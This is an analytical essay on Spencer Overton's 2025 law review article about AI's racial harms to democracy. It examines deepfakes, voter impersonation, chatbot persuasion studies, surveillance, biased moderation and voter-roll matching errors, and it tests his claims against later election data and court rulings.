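# Spencer Overton's "Overcoming Racial Harms to Democracy from Artificial Intelligence"

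## The article and the argument it starts from

*Overcoming Racial Harms to Democracy from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a law review article by Spencer Overton, a scholar of American voting law. Overton argues that artificial intelligence could stall the United States' transition to multiracial democracy, meaning one with a racially diverse population and equal legal protection for every group's political rights. He lists many harms, some deliberate, such as people posing as Black activists online, and some unintended, such as software wrongly flagging a voter's signature. He thinks existing law will fail to address most of them, and he offers four principles for the people who build, use and regulate AI.

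Overton is a professor at George Washington University Law School, where he founded and directs the Multiracial Democracy Project, a research group that studies how American election institutions can adapt to a more diverse population. In a November 2025 interview, the Kettering Foundation's *AI Is Coming for Democracy*, he traced his interest in AI to 2016, when Russian operatives posed as African Americans on Facebook and urged Black voters to stay home. He first turned to Section 230, the federal provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. When he later set up the project, he found that other scholars had written about AI and race in criminal justice and employment but had written little about democracy.

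Some of the article's material comes from *Testimony of Spencer Overton* (2023), which he gave to a House subcommittee on 8 November 2023 at a hearing on deepfakes, which are synthetic video, audio or images that pass for records of real people or events. Much of the testimony concerned women. Overton cited a count by the website Home Security Heroes that pornography made up 98 percent of deepfake videos online and that 99 percent of it featured women. He treated this as a political problem because such abuse drives women out of public life. On race, he described a fake video in which a New York middle school principal appeared to threaten Black students, and a probable deepfake of a Chicago mayoral candidate that circulated on the eve of the 2023 election. He also warned of foreign interference and of detection software that works less well on people of color. The passages on Russian impersonation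 reappear in the article almost word for word. The article adds material on election offices, voter rolls, ballot signatures and police surveillance.

Overton posted a draft in 2024 on SSRN, a repository for unpublished papers, and announced it in a post of the same title on Election Law Blog. The abstract hardly changed before the article was published in January 2025, though "discriminatory voting restrictions" was dropped from its list of examples. By autumn 2024, GW Law's *Great Equalizer or Threat to Democracy?* (2024), in the law school's magazine, had also announced a companion article on what AI could do for inclusive democracy. Overton calls the published article the first comprehensive treatment of AI's racial harms to democracy. He credits earlier scholars with work on AI and public deliberation and on deepfakes in elections, and he relies heavily on a 2022 student note by Sarah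 Bender for the automation of election administration. His contribution is to bring these topics together around race.

### From two laws of 1965 to a motive for manipulation

Overton's argument begins with two acts Congress passed in 1965. The Voting Rights Act targeted literacy tests and other devices that had kept Black citizens from voting. The immigration act barred racial discrimination in admissions and repealed quotas that had favored northern and western Europe. Europeans made up 75 percent of the country's immigrants in 1960 and 12 percent in 2010. Overton reports that people of color grew from 15 percent of the population in 1960 to 41 percent in 2020, and he expects them to be a majority by 2050. They held under one percent of seats in Congress in 1945 and hold more than a quarter now.

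Overton qualifies these figures in his footnotes. Part of the recent growth comes from better census questions, which record more people as multiracial, and the 1965 immigration act also placed new limits on migration from Latin America. He only briefly addresses the further difficulty that a majority made up of everyone who is not white is a statistical category, whose members may not vote alike.

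The second step is racially polarized voting, a pattern in which voters of different racial groups tend to prefer different candidates. In 2016 Donald Trump won 58 percent of white voters and 8 percent of Black voters, a gap of 50 points. The gap was 39 points between white and Latino voters, and the same between white and Asian American voters. Gaps between other demographic groups were smaller: just over 30 points between Protestants and people with no religion, 15 between married and single voters, 11 between men and women, and 4 between high and low earners. Overton, who takes these numbers from the political scientist Zoltan Hajnal and gives no figure for education, concludes that race is the most significant demographic factor in American voting.

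Overton then turns to what he calls cultural anxiety, the fear of losing status as the population changes. He cites the political scientist Ashley Jardina, who found that 30 to 40 percent of white Americans identify strongly as white, and that this identity has gained political force because many of them feel they are losing power. With Robert Mickey, Jardina also found that whites with a stronger sense of racial solidarity are more willing to support leaders who sidestep democratic norms. These findings are correlations, and Overton himself cites a competing finding by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik that only 13.1 percent of respondents would vote against their own party's candidate for violating democratic principles. If so few voters of any kind punish such conduct, party loyalty may explain much of what looks like racial anxiety. That would complicate Overton's account of why norms weaken,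 but it would not undermine his next step, since politicians who break the rules would face little punishment from voters either way.

Overton next considers the incentives of a politician whose supporters are a shrinking share of the electorate. The politician can try to win over the growing groups, but he can also change the voting rules or district lines to limit their influence, discourage them from turning out, or rally his existing base with racial appeals. These other tactics are easy to target when race predicts how people vote. Overton grants that politicians have a motive to use them without AI, but he sees "no reason to expect they would refrain from deploying a new tool". In his argument, AI makes the old tactics cheaper and more precise.

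In the Kettering interview, Overton supported this with historical examples: the film *The Birth of a Nation*, the cheap radios the Nazis distributed, and the message boards white supremacists used in the 1980s. He also gave the counterexample of the civil rights leaders who used television to show the country what was happening in the South. These precedents show that political movements pick up new media quickly, but not which side gains. Showing that a group has a motive and a cheap tool is also not the same as measuring an effect on turnout.

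### Whether the vote gaps have held

Overton's figures stop at 2016, so they do not cover two later shifts among Black and Latino voters. Trump gained ground with both groups in 2024, winning roughly four in ten Hispanic voters and about a quarter of Black men, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). Much of this reversed in the November 2026 midterms, when Republican House candidates won about a third of Hispanic voters and one in ten Black men.

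The gaps don't support reading the reversal as a return to earlier levels of polarization. The table compares Overton's figures for 2016 with gaps calculated from the national poll in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026).

| Groups compared | Gap in Trump's share, 2016 (points) | Gap in Republican House share, 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black voters | 50 | 42 |
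| White and Latino voters | 39 | 16 |
| White and Asian American voters | 39 | 22 |
| Men and women | 11 | 9 |

The comparison is rough because it uses different surveys for a presidential race and a midterm. The 2016 gap also implies that only 19 percent of Latino voters backed Trump, and a survey that found more Latino support for him that year would show the gap narrowing less. Still, the differences are large. The gap between white and Black voters narrowed almost entirely because white voters left the Republicans in a bad year for the party, and it could widen again. The gap between white and Latino voters narrowed mainly because Latino voters were more Republican than in 2016, even after the Democratic recovery.

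The gap between Latino and white voters reopened only a little in 2026, because nearly everyone shifted in the same direction. *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026) compared House margins across the two most recent elections and found that Latino voters moved 21 points toward the Democrats, while white men and white women each moved 17.

What does this do to the premise? Race still separates Black from white voters far more than sex separates men from women. But the claim that racial polarization is increasing, which Overton makes in the present tense on data that end in 2016, does not fit the decade since. Age has also become a serious competitor. In the ABC News poll the Republican share was 26 points higher among voters of 65 and over than among those under 30, a wider gap than the one between white and Latino voters. (Cut the electorate at 45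 instead and the age gap falls to 17, about the same size.)

The incentive argument still holds despite this, but more strongly for some groups than for others. If an operative wants to hurt Democrats by keeping people at home, the 2026 figures imply that deterring a hundred typical Black voters loses the Democrats a net 80 votes. The same number of Asian American voters would lose them 41, Latino voters 27, and voters under 30, of any race, 47. The electoral motive to target Black voters therefore remains about as strong as Overton supposed, while the motive to target Latino voters as a bloc has weakened a great deal and now varies by place. In Texas about six in ten Hispanic voters backed the Democratic Senate candidate, but Trump had won Hispanic voters in Florida two years earlier. Overton warns in a footnote that Latino and Asian American voters are not monoliths, and the point deserves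 more weight than that.

### The Voting Rights Act in outline

Three parts of the Voting Rights Act matter to the argument. Section 2 prohibits state and local governments from discriminating in voting on the basis of race, color or membership in a language minority. It applies nationwide, and voters can sue under it. It covers rules that make voting harder for one group. It also covers vote dilution, usually through district maps, which weakens a group's power to elect the candidates it prefers even though its members can still vote. Since Congress amended the section in 1982, plaintiffs have been able to win by showing discriminatory results, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate.

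The Supreme Court has since made that harder. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), it told judges to consider how far a voting rule departs from standard practice in 1982, and it held that voters must tolerate the "usual burdens of voting". Overton objects that 1982 is a poor baseline for elections that use AI. His example is an election official who moves extended early-voting hours from Thursday to Wednesday because software predicts that the change will lower turnout among opposing voters, most of whom are people of color. He thinks the move would probably survive a Section 2 suit if there were no evidence of intentional racial discrimination.

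Fifteen months after the article appeared, the Court narrowed Section 2 again. *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided 6–3 on 29 April 2026, struck down a congressional map with a second majority-Black district and, according to JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026), overhauled the framework that courts had used for four decades. Observers disagreed about how much remains. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) said the decision "all but guts" the Act, while the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) reported that the justices had stopped short of gutting Section 2. The case concerned maps, and a suit over ballot software would raise different questions, but the ruling moved the law in the direction Overton feared.

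Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act prohibits intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, and it applies to private individuals as well as officials. A deepfake warning people that they will lose their Medicaid benefits if they vote by mail might violate it. Overton doubts that a message giving the wrong election day would, because it deceives voters without threatening them.

Preclearance worked differently from both. Under the 1965 Act, certain states and localities, mostly in the South, could not change their voting rules until federal officials or a federal court approved the change. The state or locality had to show that the change was not discriminatory before it took effect. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places the requirement covered. The Court left the requirement itself in place, but Congress has not enacted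 a new formula, so almost no jurisdiction has to comply. For Overton's subject, the main loss is this advance review. A county once subject to preclearance can now adopt a new system for checking registrations or signatures without federal approval, and a voter who suspects bias has to find it, document it and sue afterwards.

### What counts as AI

Overton adopts the definition of AI used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose wording many governments have borrowed. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This is broad enough to include programs that look for duplicate entries on voter rolls or compare a signature on an envelope with one on file, though Overton acknowledges that some technologists would call the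 simpler ones ordinary data science.

Election offices were using such programs well before chatbots, so researchers have had time to measure their errors, and including them gives the article some of its firmest numbers. But those numbers aren't evidence that recent advances in AI have made anything worse.

Overton leaves out redistricting, although algorithms that generate millions of possible maps would probably meet the definition. He argues that gerrymandering is fairly simple mathematics, and that justices willing to tolerate it and to cut back the Voting Rights Act are a bigger danger than better software. *Callais* supports his point about the justices.

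He also sets aside AI that escapes human control, whose implications for democracy he calls "speculative at best", and he classes generative AI as "narrow", meaning that it completes specific tasks in specific domains. That label quickly became dated. By late 2026, general-purpose models were working as agents, carrying out long sequences of steps with little supervision. They often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and consumer versions could browse the web, send email and make purchases. None of this requires AI that escapes human control, and it matters more to an argument based on cheaper tools than the scenarios Overton excluded, because an agent can do work for which a political operative once had to hire staff.

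## Deliberate uses of AI against voters and election offices

### Posing as Black and Latino voters

On Election Day 2016, a Facebook page called Williams & Kalvin, supposedly run by two Black men in Atlanta, ran an advertisement urging Black users to boycott the election, claiming that both presidential candidates were racists. The page belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran covert influence campaigns. Overton treats this operation as a preview of what AI will make easier. Black Americans were 12.7 percent of the population, but about 37 percent of the agency's Facebook pages focused on Black audiences, who supplied almost half of the clicks on its advertisements. He also cites Deen Freelon and colleagues, who found that posing as a Black activist was by far the best predictor of whether people engaged with disinformation. Overton does not estimate how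 many people stayed home, which can't be inferred from clicks.

Americans have also posed as Black people online. From 2016 to about 2019, non-Black extremists joined an online debate about "Blaxit", the idea of Black Americans leaving the country, and used fake Black accounts to make Blaxit look like a mass movement.

AI lets people who want to deceive voters write more fluently and produce more content. Outsiders posing as Spanish speakers once had to hire one, who might expose the scheme, and a misused idiom could reveal a fake account. One Russian operation in 2017 cost $12.2 million, but Overton expects a lone individual to manage something similar with a translation tool and a voice generator. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer and whistleblower, made much the same point before the 2026 midterms. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) also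 quotes her as saying that propagandists can keep altering a post slightly until one version gets past a platform's moderators.

Overton's most detailed example is hypothetical. Two days before a close election, someone releases fake audio of a confidential Oval Office meeting. In it, the president and the leaders of the Black and Hispanic caucuses in Congress seem to agree to phase out federal money for historically Black colleges and for institutions that serve Hispanic and Native American students. Thousands of differently worded posts then appear, apparently from outraged people of color. Fake research papers attributed to Black political scientists and fake local news reports with interviews of Latino students also appear, and all of these items seem to confirm one another.

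All of this is now cheap to produce, but it is harder to get enough of the right people to see and believe it before everyone on the recording denies it.

The 2020 robocalls that Overton also cites suggest how little money AI can save in such a campaign. Two political operatives, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, had a message sent to 85,307 phone numbers, targeting cities with large Black populations. In it, a woman calling herself Tamika Taylor, from a "civil rights organization", said that police would use mail voters' details to find people with old warrants, that credit card companies would use them to collect debts, and that health officials wanted them for mandatory vaccination. According to the court's account in FindLaw's *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Jacob Wohl*, the men found a Black voice actress on Craigslist, paid her about $250, and sent the calling company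 a check for $1,000. If that check covered all the calls, they spent about a cent and a half per number, and a synthetic voice would have saved them only the actress's fee.

### What Section 11(b) reaches

In March 2023 a federal court in New York ruled on those calls under Section 11(b), the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidation. It held that a message is intimidating if a reasonable recipient, knowing the context, would see it as a threat of injury intended to deter voting. The injury can be legal or economic, or it can be surveillance or the exposure of private information. The court found such threats in the calls' warnings about arrest, debt and vaccination, which it interpreted in light of Black Americans' history with police, lenders and medical experiments.

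The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the defendants had a racial motive or meant to intimidate, or that anyone had failed to vote. Two of the plaintiffs, a couple who had planned to vote by mail during the pandemic, went to the polls instead.

A message that merely gives the wrong election day still falls outside this test, as Overton expected. The difficulty is that Section 11(b) does not mention deceit. Free speech law may be a lesser obstacle, since the court said the government could have prohibited the calls' false statements about easily checked facts even if the calls had not been threats.

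A later case has made the distinction less clear. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary, the political consultant Steve Kramer used AI to imitate President Biden's voice in nearly 10,000 calls to the state's voters. The voice told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", implying that they could not vote in both. The calls did not mention police or debts, but a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire still concluded in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025) that Kramer had violated Section 11(b). According to the League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, the final judgment went against him on all four claims and permanently barred him from similar campaigns.

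The judgment against Kramer qualifies Overton's doubt about deception, but it is a weak precedent. Kramer never appeared, so the court took the factual allegations against him as true. It also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under Section 11(b). Other courts disagree on that, and if private citizens cannot sue, enforcement depends on the Attorney General. A jury had earlier acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025) reports that he said he would not pay the $22,500 the court awarded to three voters. All three had recognized the call as a fake and voted anyway. Kramer had targeted Democrats rather than a racial group.

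### Chatbots and microtargeted advertisements

Microtargeting uses personal data to send tailored messages to individuals or very small groups. In Overton's example, an advertiser in 2016 or 2020 might have addressed Latinos in Austin, Texas, as one audience of 150,000. With AI, the advertiser could write a separate message for Latinas in their twenties who support the soccer team FC Dallas, have a child in elementary school and belong to no political party.

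Overton doubts that this precision makes political messages much more effective. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that matching a political message to one characteristic of its audience generally worked better than other strategies, but that matching it to several added little. Katherine Haenschen found that most Facebook advertisements did not raise turnout among people unlikely to vote. The exception was an abortion-rights message, which raised turnout by 1.66 percentage points among women in a competitive district.

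Overton thinks chatbots are more dangerous because they can answer back. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 believers in conspiracy theories argue with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that replied to each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the drop persisted two months later. If an inexpensive chatbot that can argue indefinitely can talk people out of a false belief, Overton reasons, someone could train one to increase racial distrust or disengagement from politics. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the chatbot in the study had facts to support its arguments, which a chatbot spreading falsehoods would lack.

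Two experiments published in December 2025 tested political persuasion more directly. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election to talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

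*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, reports the larger experiment, which involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

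Overton therefore seems right to worry more about conversation than about advertisements. His scenario of a chatbot that tailors its arguments to a person's old posts seems less likely, since a chatbot without that information persuades nearly as well. But these experiments measured opinions of candidates and policies, and his argument depends on an effect on turnout, specifically among voters of color. Average shifts in opinion across a whole sample cannot show that effect.

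The participants had also agreed to have the conversation. That limitation matters less now that voters consult AI on their own. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary. Only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source. Political groups on the left and right now study how models describe candidates, and some advise campaigns on how to change the models' answers.

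Overton also objects to covert manipulation regardless of the size of its effect. He regards it as a continuation of cultural conquest for people whose families went through forced assimilation in Indian boarding schools, or whose teachers punished them for speaking Spanish. He admits that no clear line separates manipulation from ordinary campaigning, and a regulator would have to draw one.

### Racial fear and doubts about real evidence

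The same tools can also influence white voters. Overton recalls that opponents darkened Barack Obama's skin in video advertisements in 2008, and he expects ordinary users to produce similar manipulations in bulk. Most white supremacists no longer belong to organized groups, so they benefit from software that lets one person produce as much propaganda as an office could. He worries particularly about those who try to look moderate and use false accounts to move their ideas into mainstream debates on immigration. But he offers no measurement of whether AI propaganda wins them recruits or increases cultural anxiety.

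People can also exploit the existence of fakes without making any. Once people know that video can be synthetic, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake, which Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. Overton imagines Black teenagers who film a police officer killing their friend and then face claims that the video is a deepfake. Those claims would make it harder for them to win support, especially across racial lines.

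Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested a version of this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation regained some support when people had read about the scandal, but the tactic largely failed when people had seen it on video. This is somewhat reassuring for the teenagers, but it may not last, because the experiments came before today's video generators and people may trust footage less now.

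Overton relies on a 2007 Pew survey to support his claim that AI will deepen distrust along racial lines. In that survey, *Americans and Social Trust*, 61 percent of Black respondents and 53 percent of Latinos reported low trust, compared with 32 percent of whites. But the survey measured trust in other people. Overton himself notes that white Americans' trust in government fell below that of Americans of color in 2008 and has stayed relatively low.

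### Surveillance of protesters

In June 2020, a few weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, the data company Mobilewalla published a profile of the people protesting his death. The company had data from 16,902 phones at demonstrations in Atlanta, Los Angeles, Minneapolis and New York. It used AI to infer the owners' race, age and gender from their phones' movements, device identifiers and browsing histories.

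Mobilewalla's report was public, but such companies also sell data to government. Overton reports that the Department of Homeland Security paid two firms millions of dollars for phone location data without getting a warrant. Police used AI tools to follow the Floyd protests through social media posts, and campus police at hundreds of colleges bought similar monitoring software. With AI, agencies can guess who belongs to which group, or pick out dissenting posts from millions, without an officer reading them.

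Overton is concerned that people who fear government monitoring will censor themselves. In a survey by Jonathon Penney, 62 percent of respondents said that such monitoring would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, though only 22 percent said "much less likely". Elizabeth Stoycheff and colleagues told participants that the government was watching their online activity and found that this deterred Muslims in America from online political activity substantially more than it deterred the general public. Overton also cites a graduate student who kept quiet in 2020 about an order suspending work visas for fear of losing their own.

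The comparison between Muslims and the general public is the most useful of these findings because it shows an unequal effect. But all three findings concern online speech, and none shows that anyone stayed away from a demonstration. Surveillance also deters people only if they know about it. Most of the people in Mobilewalla's data presumably did not know about the surveillance at the time, so it could not have kept them at home, but the publicity might make them hesitate before the next protest.

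### Pressure on local election offices

County and municipal officials run American elections, and people of color are now a majority in about 400 counties. Some of these are large metropolitan counties in closely divided states, where a delay affecting a small share of voters could affect the statewide result. Others are rural and can't afford much protection. Black and Latino voters already face longer lines, and in the 2018 election they waited about 45 percent longer than white voters.

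Overton describes several ways to overload an election office. Activists can file mass challenges to voters' eligibility based on poor data, and have already done so in counties with above-average minority populations. Since 2020, believers in election fraud have flooded officials with public records requests just before elections. AI makes each challenge or request quicker to write and harder to recognize as part of a batch. It can also help hackers write code or imitate a supervisor's voice to get a password.

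Section 11(b) may offer little protection against challenges. In January 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia found in *Fair Fight, Inc. et al v. Engelbrecht et al* that True the Vote, which had organized mass challenges in the state, had not violated the section.

Harassment is the best documented of these pressures. In a Brennan Center survey, officials in counties where people of color are a majority were twice as likely to report threats as those in majority-white counties. Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, both Black, counted ballots in Georgia in 2020. Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, narrated clips of surveillance video as if they showed Freeman committing fraud, and someone created a fake Instagram account on which she appeared to confess. Investigators quickly debunked the accusation, but people wrote that she should hang, and the FBI told her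 that she was not safe in her home. Misleading commentary on real footage and one fake account were enough to cause this, and a deepfake might convince more people.

There is much less evidence of AI-assisted attacks on election offices. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) reports that Check Point, a security company, found about 1,300 newly registered web domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026. Criminals can use such addresses to imitate official sites, but campaigns and civic groups also register them in an election year.

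### What happened in 2024 and 2026

The main objection to this part of Overton's article is that the predicted surge in AI deception did not come when expected. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says the 2024 presidential election "was supposed to be" the first AI election. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a database of AI use in that year's elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated on political and social topics during the year's major elections.

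Such counts include only the cases someone noticed. Overton points out that WhatsApp and similar encrypted services, which are prone to disinformation in languages other than English, have no independent fact-checkers. Still, the claim that AI deception changed the 2024 result needs evidence, and these reviews found little.

AI was widespread in campaign advertising by the 2026 midterms. Xinhua reported that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements, had identified 220 AI-generated ones with more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project said its figure was almost certainly too low. The spending averages over $600,000 per advertisement, presumably mostly for airtime, so campaigns still paid heavily to show images that were nearly free to make.

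Some of these examples fit Overton's forecast about cultural anxiety. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim Democrat running for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". In September 2025 Trump had posted an AI video that put a sombrero and false mustache on Hakeem Jeffries, the Black leader of the House Democrats. A month later Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted, then deleted, an AI advertisement against Zohran Mamdani in which a Black shoplifter wore a keffiyeh. Other examples were merely partisan, such as one showing a Republican embracing Hillary Clinton. The Wesleyan total does not show how much was spent on racial appeals.

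The clearest racial examples came from prominent American politicians acting openly, whereas Overton expected much of the danger to come from foreign agents and anonymous individuals in disguise. There is much less evidence for his forecasts about impersonating communities of color, using chatbots to discourage voting and disabling county offices. Before the vote, The Immigrant Magazine's *Election Disinformation 2026* (2026) relayed experts' warnings that misleading messages would keep eligible immigrants at home. In laboratory tests, researchers had also shown that several chatbots would produce realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an *Atlantic* article excerpted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).

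Walker (2026) reported in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that most of the AI advertisements came from Republican campaigns. Republicans then lost ground with nearly every group. The advertisements may have saved them some votes in particular races, but they did not produce a visible national advantage.

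## Bias that nobody intends: language models, moderation, voter rolls and ballot signatures

Nobody intends the other group of harms Overton describes. A county or company installs software for an ordinary reason, such as saving staff time, and the software works worse for some racial groups than for others.

Bias often starts with the training data. A model learns patterns from examples, so it learns little about people who rarely appear in them. Overton imagines an image generator trained on portraits of American presidents, all of them men and all but one white. It would be unlikely to generate an image of a Black woman as president.

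Even with fuller data, a model can still default to whatever is most common, an effect Overton calls homogenization. Suppose seven of ten people labeling a social media post mark it as offensive, while three who know the slang mark it as harmless. If a developer trains a system on the majority vote, the system won't learn from the other three's labels.

Leaving race out of the data doesn't solve the problem either, because other facts, which researchers call proxies, can reveal it. These include a person's college, musical tastes and online friends. The Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022) had no racial data on voters and estimated each person's race from surname and address. A model can make the same inference without being asked to, and outsiders can't easily tell when it has.

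### Chatbots' opinions and their Spanish

Overton fears that chatbots will repeat the outlook of the people who write most online. His evidence is mixed. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that several language models' opinions were closest to those of lower-income, moderate, Protestant or Catholic Americans, while the opinions of OpenAI's models leaned toward those of liberal, well-educated and well-off Americans. Neither pattern is plainly racial. Overton admits in a footnote that some models may underrepresent older, less racially diverse groups.

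A 2024 audit by Amit Haim and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about people with different names, in scenarios that included predicting the outcome of an election. Names associated with Black women got the least favorable results. Developers can also overcorrect for bias, as Google did in February 2024 when its Gemini chatbot generated images of racially diverse Nazis.

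The argument about language is stronger. People of color make up just over 40 percent of the population, but in 2013 they made up more than 86 percent of residents with limited English. A chatbot that works badly in Spanish or Vietnamese therefore mostly affects people of color. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that most of GPT-4's training text was in English, and an employee wrote on a support forum that "any good Spanish results are a bonus". Training on more web text might not help much, because a large share of the online text in other languages is machine-translated from English.

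Overton's election example is a California state chatbot that, in January 2024, could not answer in Spanish some questions it answered in English. His evidence is a screenshot from UnidosUS, a Latino advocacy group. It shows that the fault existed but not how common it was. He also accepts that the same technology could translate ballot measures and help voters who read poorly.

If a polling place's voice assistant works less well for Latino voters and some of them give up on voting, the Latinos who do vote, including those who never used the assistant, have fewer allies in electing the candidate they prefer. Overton therefore treats the faulty assistant as a source of vote dilution as well as an obstacle to individual voters.

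These findings describe models that companies have since replaced. Measuring how much of the gap remains would require asking a current chatbot the same election questions in both languages.

### Moderation and deepfake detectors

Social media companies use AI to decide which posts and accounts to remove. In 2020, Facebook employees told NBC News about internal research on the company's Instagram platform. The research had found that Instagram's automated system was about 50 percent more likely to disable the accounts of Black users in the United States than those of users whose activity suggested they were white. A year earlier, Maarten Sap and colleagues had found that moderation algorithms were more than twice as likely to flag tweets as offensive if they were written in Black vernacular. This could happen without data on anyone's race because dialect was a good enough proxy.

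Moderation cost Black users legitimate posts and accounts, but it left Spanish speakers exposed to more falsehoods without a warning. A 2020 study by the campaign group Avaaz found that Facebook put no warning on 70 percent of the Spanish-language misinformation the group examined, compared with 29 percent in English.

Dhanaraj Thakur, who leads a technology program within Overton's research project, thinks uniform treatment is part of the problem. In *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'*, Thakur (2026) cites a report that Facebook's tools treated hate speech against white and Black people alike, although the abuse of people of color was more severe. He adds that moderation systems misclassify posts about racism as racist posts. His essay gives no new error rates, so it does not show whether the gaps of 2019 and 2020 have narrowed.

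Loc Trinh and Yan Liu (2021) tested three popular deepfake detectors and found that their error rates differed by up to 10.7 percentage points across groups defined by race and gender. They warned that detectors could mislabel genuine images of Asian or African women as fake 1.5 to 3 times as often as those of white men. Such a mistake could discredit a real video of police misconduct.

Detectors can also make the opposite mistake and miss a fake. In a 2022 presentation, Patrick Hall and Andrew Burt estimated that for every 1,000 deepfakes a system caught with white faces, it would catch 821 with Black faces and 694 with South Asian ones. That would make it easier to get away with impersonating a Black candidate than a white one. Both tests came before today's video generators, and a detector's old error rates are weak evidence of how well it handles new kinds of fakes.

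### How a voter ends up on a list of movers

Election records provide better evidence, because researchers can sometimes find out what happened to the people a system flagged. Officials have to update voter rolls, since as many as one in eight registrations may be out of date. Morse, Orey and Bautista (2025) report in *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* that some advocacy groups equate removal with disenfranchisement, while others complain that the lists are "dirty".

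At the time of the main study, 30 states and the District of Columbia shared this work through a nonprofit, the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC). A member state sends ERIC its voter list and driver's license records. ERIC looks for the same people in other states' records and in the Postal Service's change-of-address file. The matching typically compares full names, dates of birth and, where available, the last four digits of Social Security numbers. If another record seems to show a newer address, ERIC flags the voter. The state mails a postcard to the registered address, and if nobody answers, it makes the registration inactive or removes it.

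The match can be wrong because it joins the records of two different people. It can also link the right person to the wrong address, for example when someone moves away and then comes back.

ERIC's rules bar states from disclosing whom it has flagged, but Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, identified flagged voters in Wisconsin from public poll books. In October 2017 ERIC flagged 341,855 Wisconsin voters. Only 6,153 replied to confirm their address, and the state removed the other 335,702 from the rolls. After some of them turned up to vote in February 2018, officials restored about 12,000 registrations and listed most of the rest in special poll books. Anyone in those books who still lived at the old address could sign and vote. The researchers sampled the books and checked the names against the state's voter file.

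About 4 percent of the people in the books voted at the address that was supposedly out of date. The basic estimate was 2.7 percent for white registrants and 6.5 percent for minority registrants. Overton's figure of "141% higher" is the difference of 3.8 points divided by 2.7.

The published study has the same two rates as the 2020 working paper Overton cited, but he misdescribes the group they apply to. His footnote says that 9 percent of everyone who voted in Wisconsin in 2018 voted from a flagged address, which would be more than 200,000 people. The 9 percent is a share of only the flagged people who voted, and the study's estimate is just under 10,000 people. The rates of 2.7 and 6.5 percent are shares of everyone in the poll books, including people who did not vote. They are minimum error rates, because the study could not detect flagged people who had not moved and did not vote. Among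 flagged people who voted, the rates rise to roughly 10 and 19 percent, and the gap falls from 141 percent to about 100 percent.

"People of color" is also too broad a label for the result. The rate was about 8 percent for Black registrants and 5 to 6 percent for Hispanic registrants, while Asian registrants did not differ significantly from whites. Huber and colleagues had expected apartment buildings and relatives with the same surname to explain much of the gap, but neither did. They suspect that people who move often have address histories that are hard to put in order. About a third of the gap disappeared when they compared people within the same municipality.

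The study can't show how many people lost their vote, because it detects errors only among people who managed to vote. Huber and colleagues also caution against using their results to argue that states should leave ERIC, because a large majority of the people ERIC flagged really had moved.

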